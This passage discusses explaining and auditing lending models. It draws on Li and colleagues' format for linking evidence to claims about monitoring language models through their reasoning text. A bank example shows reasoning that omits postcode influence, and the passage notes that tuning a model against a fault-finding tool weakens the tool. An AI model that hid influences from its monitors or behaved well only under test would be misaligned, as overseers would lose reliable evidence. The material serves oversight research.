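But the first stage is still a complex model. If it treats a seasonal business as unsteady, the weights won't reveal this. The scores may also carry more information than their names suggest. If the revenue score can take any value from 0 to 1, training might lead the model to give slightly lower scores to companies in certain postcodes, and the second stage would use those lower scores in its decision. An auditor would have to check that the score reflects only revenue. She would face the same difficulty as researchers who can't tell whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male".

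*XNNTab* (2025) instead gets readable parts by applying sparse autoencoders to a neural network for tabular data. The resulting model beat standard readable models on nearly every dataset and matched complex ones on some, though at least one complex model did better on one dataset. Making a model readable may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on tabular data. But the features come from the network, so someone still has to work out what each one means, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck choose the concepts in advance.

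### One record, several reports

A developer could also keep a single record of evidence about a model and report it differently to each audience. Zhou and Danks give a good argument for this, although their main aim is to distinguish what different people need. They say people affected by a system need to know which changes to the input would have changed the result. Users, such as loan officers, need to know what the system is for and when it works. Engineers need to know how it works inside so they can change it. Zhou and Danks think that moving from affected people to engineers mostly means adding information, so a record detailed enough for the engineers would contain nearly everything the others need.

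Overseers don't fit neatly into this scheme. A lending regulator needs the same kind of information as an affected person, but about thousands of people. An overseer who must judge whether a language model behaves well only during tests needs to know about its internals. Zhou and Danks define their groups by people's goals, not their jobs, so they would presumably count this overseer as an engineer. But they also reassure companies that only engineers need the confidential details, and that reassurance fails if the engineers include government overseers.

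They also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals. A loan officer may work well while believing that a model "checks whether people can afford the repayments", when it actually predicts default from whatever correlates with it. The simplification is harmless as long as the officer never meets a case where the difference matters. But if the lender used it in a letter to a regulator, the lender would be deciding for the regulator which differences matter. A shared record is safer if overseers can trace any simplified statement back to its evidence.

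Reports to different audiences can also improve each other. Orgad and colleagues point out that a clinician who complains about an unreliable explanation may alert engineers to a fault in the model.

### Marking each link in a claim

Li and colleagues showed in experiments that a monitor can fail even when it has a model's full reasoning, and can succeed without needing that reasoning. They propose a standard format for linking evidence to claims about overseeing language models through their reasoning text. They cite a survey in which roughly a quarter of papers on such text treated it as evidence that a model was interpretable.

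In their format, each claim comes with a short statement of the property claimed, the material examined and the cases covered. The statement also lists the links between the model and the conclusion, and marks each as supported by a test, tested but unsupported, or assumed. A link can be unsupported because its test was inconclusive. A conclusion is "licensed", meaning that the evidence warrants it, if every link it needs is supported, and not licensed if any is unsupported. If none is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should describe how to test the assumption.

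Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications from small companies, and the model writes out its reasoning before each decision. A second model, the monitor, reads the file and flags refusals that may have depended on the company's postcode. To test this arrangement, the bank takes 400 refusals, replaces the postcode in each with an approved company's, and reruns the model. Sixty of the refusals become approvals.

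| Link | The bank's evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to its reasoning text | The text mentions the postcode in only 9 of the 60 cases where it changed the decision | Unsupported |
| From the reasoning text to the decision | None so far, though the bank could edit the text and see whether the decision changes | Assumed |
| From the text and decision to the monitor's verdict | The monitor flags 48 of the 60, and a simple rule based on postcodes flags 30 with as many false alarms | Supported |

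The bank may use the monitor to send similar refusals to a human reviewer, because that requires only the last link. It may treat its decisions as based on the written reasoning only if it tests the middle link. It may not send the reasoning to refused companies to explain why the model refused them, because the first link failed its test.

An engineer can use all three rows. The failed link is the most useful to her because it identifies 51 cases in which something influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning. The table that helps her debug the model also limits what the bank can tell anyone else.

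The explanation doesn't cover whether the bank may refuse companies because of their postcodes. To address that, the bank would need another link connecting the postcode's influence to the lending rules, supported by evidence about who owns the companies in each area and why the postcode is an input to the model. Li and colleagues let authors decide which links a claim requires, so the bank could include this one or leave it out. That is a reason for an outside examiner to list the required links instead.

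The marks are also coarse. In their worked example, Li and colleagues mark the monitor's link as supported because the monitor beat guessing, although a rule based on the final answer alone did just as well. That rule appears only in their full statement, so a reader of the short version might think the reasoning text had helped. Better monitors will make the choice of comparison harder. Li and colleagues note that once a monitor may outperform people, testers can't certify it by its agreement with human judgments and will need another source of truth, such as running a software exploit to see whether it works.

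### The case for sharing a method and the case for separate ones

One argument for a shared method is that everyone is asking about the same model, and rerunning it on changed inputs can answer many of their questions. The four runs that would help the engineer in the Wells Fargo example would also answer the applicant's questions about her short history and high utilization, and those of a regulator worried about age. With enough runs, anyone could calculate Shapley values against any reference they chose. A common set of results would also make it harder for a lender to give its regulator and its customers inconsistent explanations.

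This works well for small models. But with thirty factors, a single applicant and a single reference already give more than a billion combinations, and a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could list. So someone has to choose which runs to do and which results to report, and the right choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

Cheon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for separate methods. They found no setting in which refused applicants could reliably use a standard list of important features to get a decision reversed. Their own method, designed for that purpose, scores each feature by whether changing it would help. For the logistic regression model on the home-equity dataset, it gave applicants an average of 2.3 reasons out of a possible four. That list is better for an applicant but would be worse for a regulator, because it can omit a factor that may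 have caused the refusal but that nobody can change, such as age.

Another argument for separate methods would apply even if one method produced the ideal output for everyone. Once engineers have changed a model until a tool stops finding faults, a clean result from that tool is weaker evidence for an overseer. The same is true of signals used in training.

This argument applies only to sharing the final test. A lender's engineers and its examiner could still use the same program to rerun the model, provided the examiner chose her own applicants and the lender didn't know in advance which ones she would choose.
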